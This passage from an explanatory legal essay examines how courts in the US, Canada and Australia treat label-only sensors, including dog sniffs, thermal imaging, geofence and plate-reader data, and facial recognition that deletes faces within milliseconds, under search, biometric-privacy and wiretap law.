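The court applied the same reasoning to a chemical test in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Employees of a delivery company had found white powder in a damaged parcel, and a federal agent tested a trace of it for cocaine. The court held that the test did not invade any privacy that the law protects. A positive result reveals only that the powder is cocaine, which nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing privately because Congress has made it illegal, and a negative result reveals only that it is something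 else. Lawyers call this the binary search doctrine because the test has only two possible results.

In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), a state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for driving six miles an hour over the limit. While the trooper wrote a warning, another officer walked a dog around the car, and it led them to marijuana in the boot. The US Supreme Court held by six votes to two that the officers needed no suspicion of drugs to use the dog, as long as the sniff did not prolong the stop.

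A drug dog works much like an on-device classifier that sends one bit, but the legal doctrine on dog sniffs depends on what that bit reveals. A "cocaine" label qualifies because it cannot expose anything lawful. A vendor therefore cannot establish that the doctrine applies just by showing that its sensor sends a single bit.

"Gunshot" comes fairly close to fitting the doctrine. Firing a gun in a city street is usually a crime, though a shopkeeper may do so in self-defence, and the sensor would report that too. The police probably don't need the doctrine for gunshots, because anyone nearby can hear them. "Raised voices" does not fit, because arguing is legal, and neither does "person present". A camera that reported only stolen cars would fit much better. In Germany, by contrast, the same check would interfere with the rights of every driver whose plate the camera read.

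### When the dog is wrong

Justice David Souter, who dissented in *Caballes*, called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". He cited research in which dogs gave false positives in 12.5 to 60 per cent of tests. When a dog alerts wrongly, officers open the car, find no drugs and see whatever else the driver keeps there. Souter therefore treated the sniff as the first step of a search that can expose lawful belongings.

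His objection is stronger when few cars contain drugs, for the same reason that most gunshot alerts can be false. If one car in a hundred contained drugs, and a dog alerted to 90 per cent of those cars and 12.5 per cent of the others, officers would search about 14 cars without drugs for every car with them. But Souter left open whether police could use dogs without suspicion to look for explosives or biological weapons, the threats Garfinkel had in mind when he praised the sniffer dog.

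The Supreme Court has not adopted Souter's view. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), it held unanimously that a dog's certification or training record can be enough to justify searching a car, even if the police have no record of the dog's mistakes in the field. If courts treated classifiers the same way, a vendor's own test results could justify a search even if nobody had measured the classifier's error rate on the street.

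A federal appeals court was more careful about gunshot alerts in *United States v. Rickmon* (2020). Police in Peoria, Illinois, had stopped a car leaving the area of a ShotSpotter alert. The judges upheld the stop, but they relied partly on emergency calls that supported the alert and doubted that a single alert would have been enough to justify it.

### Homes and front doors

Even crude sensing can be a search when the target is a home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a federal agent pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house in Oregon from a car. The imager showed that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. It could not show people or pick up conversations. The Supreme Court still held, by five votes to four, that this was a search, because the agent had learned something about the inside of a home that he could otherwise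 have learned only by entering it. The device could also have revealed lawful activity, such as when somebody took a hot bath.

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this principle again in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone records. Where the Fourth Amendment applies, the quality and quantity of the information make no difference. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. This rules out the argument that a sensor aimed at a home is harmless because it reports little.

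*Kyllo* covers technology that is "not in general public use", which might become a weakness as more people buy sensors for their own homes. But a federal appeals court has already applied its reasoning to an ordinary household device. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a city-owned power company in Illinois recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. The judges held that this was a search, because the readings could reveal what people did at home, but that it was reasonable, because the city was running a power grid and not looking for crimes. They warned that easier access for the police or shorter intervals could change the result, and Marta's hall sensor reports every minute.

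*Florida v. Jardines* (2013) limits even tests for contraband. The Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they took a drug dog onto the porch of a house in Miami, because visitors have implied permission to walk up and knock but not to bring a dog to look for evidence. By the same reasoning, police would probably need a warrant to fix a perfectly accurate cocaine detector to Marta's front door.

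If a landlord installs the sensor for his own purposes, the Fourth Amendment does not apply to him, because it restricts only the government and people acting for it. The dispute would then be over whether the police need a warrant to obtain the sensor's labels from him.

### Records of where people have been

American courts long held that the Constitution does not protect the privacy of information people voluntarily give to a business. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend this rule to seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court reasoned that people can hardly avoid carrying phones, and that such records let the police trace anyone's past movements, even if nobody suspected them at the time.

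*Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026, went further. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of the bank during one hour. Google first supplied records for 19 users without their names, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours was too short a period to count as a search. The Supreme Court disagreed and left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The appeals court has scheduled a hearing, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026).

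The Fourth Amendment probably still covers labels that have had names removed. Google's first two batches of data had no names, but the U.S. Supreme Court told the appeals court to consider whether each step of the process met the requirements for a warrant. It also cited *United States v. Karo*, in which a radio beeper could reveal whether something, or someone, was in a house at a particular time. A "person present, 02:14" label from Marta's flat gives the same information.

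According to a footnote in *Chatrie*, Google moved these location records from its servers to users' phones in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Police can still seek a warrant for a particular phone, but they can't ask Google who was near a bank. This is strong evidence that keeping data on a device can prevent mass searches. On-device storage helps less with devices on lamp posts, because the city or its vendor holds them and one request could cover them all.

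*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* is probably the closest case to a label-only network. In 2020, planes photographed about 90 per cent of Baltimore for up to 12 hours a day, and the operator kept the pictures for 45 days. People appeared only as blurred dots. In 2021, a federal appeals court held by eight votes to seven that using these records to follow people was a search. The majority reasoned that the police could identify the person behind a dot from where that person spent the night or from cameras on the ground.

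A dot with a time and a position is almost the same as a "person" label with a track number. The court ruled against the programme despite its low resolution, because people could still be identified through linkage. But the decision binds federal courts in only five states, and the narrow vote suggests that judges elsewhere could easily disagree.

### The dispute over plate readers

Plate readers are now the main test of how far these decisions extend to cameras. They reduce each passing car to a plate number, a time and a place, although many also keep a photograph.

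In *United States v. Kyle*, a sheriff's deputy in Oklahoma looked up a car in license plate reader databases because it had California plates. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that he entered "traffic violation" as the reason before he had seen a violation. The databases returned more than 50 sightings of the car in several states over about a month. On 1 October 2026, Judge Sara Hill held that he had conducted an unlawful search. According to MacLean and Zwillinger's *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment* (2026), she acknowledged that nearly every other court had ruled the other way.

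Judge Bill Lewis rejected her reasoning in an Alabama case that November. He said that each camera gives only "a snapshot of the suspect's location" (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*), and he refused to speculate about what the network might later be able to do. In January, the judge in *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026) had likewise upheld a Virginia city's plate readers, but warned that adding more cameras could change the outcome.

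The vendor Flock Safety, in *What the Supreme Court’s Chatrie decision actually means for ALPR technology*, stresses that people have less privacy on public roads. The company has an obvious interest in this reading, but *Chatrie* offers some support for it. One reason the court gave for distinguishing *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police used a beeper to help follow a car, was that the car had stayed on public roads. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent cases suggest plate readers are unconstitutional. Most rulings still go against him, although some of those rulings, including Norfolk's, came before *Chatrie*.

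Higher courts may soon settle part of this. MacLean and Zwillinger list appeals before the Fourth, Fifth and Seventh Circuits, and Crocker (2026), in *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*, describes another before the Sixth. In that case, police investigating robberies near Cleveland knew a car's make, model and colour but not its plate. Those attributes were enough to lead them to a suspect when they searched two databases.

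### Which rule would govern a dense network

No American court seems to have ruled on a dense network of label-only sensors, so the results in this table are inferences from the cases above.

| Police system | Closest authority | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones that report gunshots in the street | The rule that people cannot expect privacy in what they expose to everyone | No search |
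| Cameras that report only stolen cars | *Caballes* | No search |
| Street sensors that report "person present" without track numbers | *Knotts* and most plate-reader rulings | Probably no search |
| Cameras that give each pedestrian one track number across the city | *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* | Probably a search when police consult the records |
| A sensor that reports "person present" inside a home | *Kyllo* and *Karo* | A search |

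*Carpenter* and the decisions that build on it would therefore probably matter more than the binary search doctrine for a dense network that can follow individuals. Density alone is not enough, because even a thousand gunshot microphones do not reveal anyone's route. A few dozen cameras with track numbers might reveal many people's routes.

A court could give more weight to how long the operator keeps the labels than to how quickly the device erases its video. If a camera deletes each frame within a second but the city stores the track numbers for a year, detectives can still retrace almost anyone's movements. That ability was a main concern in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

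Simmons, in *Smart Surveillance*, thinks American courts approach new technology wrongly. They tend to restore the balance between privacy and security that existed before it, which assumes that more of one always means less of the other. He wants courts to weigh each method's benefits against its drawbacks, because some new tools can protect privacy better than older ones. A gunshot sensor that replaced officers listening to the street would be an example. But judges would need reliable figures on the benefits, and New York could not say how many of its gunshot alerts were real.

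### Companies that never hold the data

The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict shops or phone makers, so people who object to private sensors have to rely on statutes. One of the strictest is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. A company "in possession of" such data must publish a policy for deleting it, and a company that collects or captures it must first get written consent. People can sue for at least $1,000.

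On-device processing can take a manufacturer outside this law. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), iPhone owners sued over the features that unlock a phone by fingerprint or face. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the case because owners chose whether to use the features, the phone stored the data in its own hardware, and owners could delete it. The judges held that possessing the data requires control over it, and that the owners had control even though Apple had written the software.

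Federal judges have disagreed about features that owners do not deliberately set up. In *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), a judge let a lawsuit proceed over an app that sorts photos by face, because the plaintiffs claimed it scanned faces automatically and that they could not turn this off. In *G.T. v. Samsung* (2024), another judge dismissed a similar case, reasoning that Samsung controlled the app but not the face data on people's phones.

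*Barnett* is little help to a company that runs sensors in public, because the company can switch off its cameras and delete the face data in them, and passers-by cannot. If a manufacturer sold a shop a sealed sensor and kept no access, the manufacturer would be in much the same position as Apple, but the shop would still have to answer the claim that it captured customers' faces. The law exempts government agencies and contractors working for them, so it would not apply to a police network in Chicago.

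### Microphones that listen without recording

A company cannot avoid wiretap law just by not recording. The federal Wiretap Act defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, and defines contents as any information about the communication's substance or meaning. The Act covers spoken words only if the speaker reasonably expects that nobody is intercepting them, and that expectation is more likely to be reasonable in a school toilet than on a busy street.

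Under this definition, a breaking-glass detector probably intercepts nothing, because its label doesn't convey anything people said. A sensor that reports emergency keywords acquires some of the meaning, and one that sends a transcript acquires nearly all of it. A "raised voices" label is harder to classify because it conveys how people spoke but not what they said. These conclusions are also inferences, because courts have rarely considered microphones that analyse speech and immediately erase it.

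Courts have treated analysis by software as a possible interception. In 2013, a federal judge in California let a case proceed over Google's automated scanning of Gmail messages. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned company helplines sued over Google software that analysed their calls. The judge let their claim under California's wiretap law proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the conversations for its own purposes, whether or not it did. Other judges in California have required evidence that a company actually used the conversations. The capability test would favour a sealed sensor over one whose maker only promises not to listen.

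Some states go further than federal law. Massachusetts forbids secret recording of speech even where the speaker has no reasonable expectation of privacy. In 2015, a trial judge there barred prosecutors from using a ShotSpotter recording of voices in the street. If the sensor had erased the voices and sent only a label, prosecutors would have had no recording to offer.

### Dogs and vending machines in Canada

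Canada's Supreme Court has ruled the opposite way from the US Supreme Court on both heat imaging and dog sniffs. In *R v Tessling* (2004), it held that photographing a house's heat from an aircraft was not a search, because the image by itself revealed little about what was happening inside. In *R v Kang-Brown* and *R v A.M.* (2008), it held that police conducted a search when they had a dog sniff a traveller's bag or a pupil's backpack. Police could do this without a warrant if they had reasonable suspicion, but they lacked it in both cases.

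Canadian police therefore probably could not defend a contraband detector by arguing that it reports only contraband. An alert about a closed bag reveals its contents, which the owner may reasonably expect to keep private even if they are illegal.

Regulators in Canada have also examined devices that hold an image only briefly. In February 2024, a student at the University of Waterloo in Ontario posted a photograph of a snack machine showing an error from a facial-recognition program. The manufacturer said the machine estimated customers' age and sex and stored no images. The university had the machines removed.

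Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner found in 2025 that the machines had collected personal information, because their cameras captured identifiable faces, however briefly. The university had no legal authority to collect it and had not told anyone. It had not known that the machines analysed faces, but the commissioner's office held it responsible and criticised the checks it made before accepting the machines. The finding is consistent with the earlier one on Cadillac Fairview's directories, whose images also lasted only milliseconds. A school in Ontario that buys a sensor therefore has good reason to find out what the sensor captures, even if the supplier says it stores nothing.

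### Four milliseconds at Bunnings

Australia's leading case concerns Bunnings, a chain of hardware shops. Between 2018 and 2021, it used facial recognition in 62 stores to look for people it linked to theft or violence. The system compared each customer's face with a list of these people. If a face did not match, the system deleted it after an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*.

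The Privacy Commissioner ruled in 2024 that Bunnings had broken the law by collecting sensitive information without consent, and that it had not properly informed customers. Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the decision.

In early 2026, the tribunal agreed with the commissioner that Bunnings had collected biometric data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The company's system erased faces in four milliseconds, about 15 times faster than the Orléans detectors erased sound, yet the French regulator decided that those detectors, on their own, did not process personal data. The two decisions apply different laws, but they are compatible because a complete face can identify someone even when it is held that briefly, while 64 milliseconds of sound, a sixth of a word, probably can't.

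However, the tribunal overturned the finding on consent. Australian law allows a company to collect sensitive information without consent in some situations, including when it is dealing with suspected serious wrongdoing. Bright Law's *Case note* reports that the tribunal considered facial recognition a suitable and effective response to crime by repeat offenders. Rapid deletion can still help a company because it reduces the intrusion the tribunal must weigh against the benefit.

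Critics worry about how other shops will use the ruling, as in Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*. Mallesons thinks the decision depends heavily on its facts and does not approve facial recognition in general. That seems the better reading, since a shop that used the same cameras to choose advertisements could not justify them by pointing to violence against its staff.

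According to the regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the tribunal also found that Bunnings had not given customers proper notice and should have carried out a formal, documented assessment of the risks. An Australian shop has to tell customers that it is scanning their faces, even if it deletes every unmatched face within milliseconds. The OAIC has since revised its advice to shops in *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.
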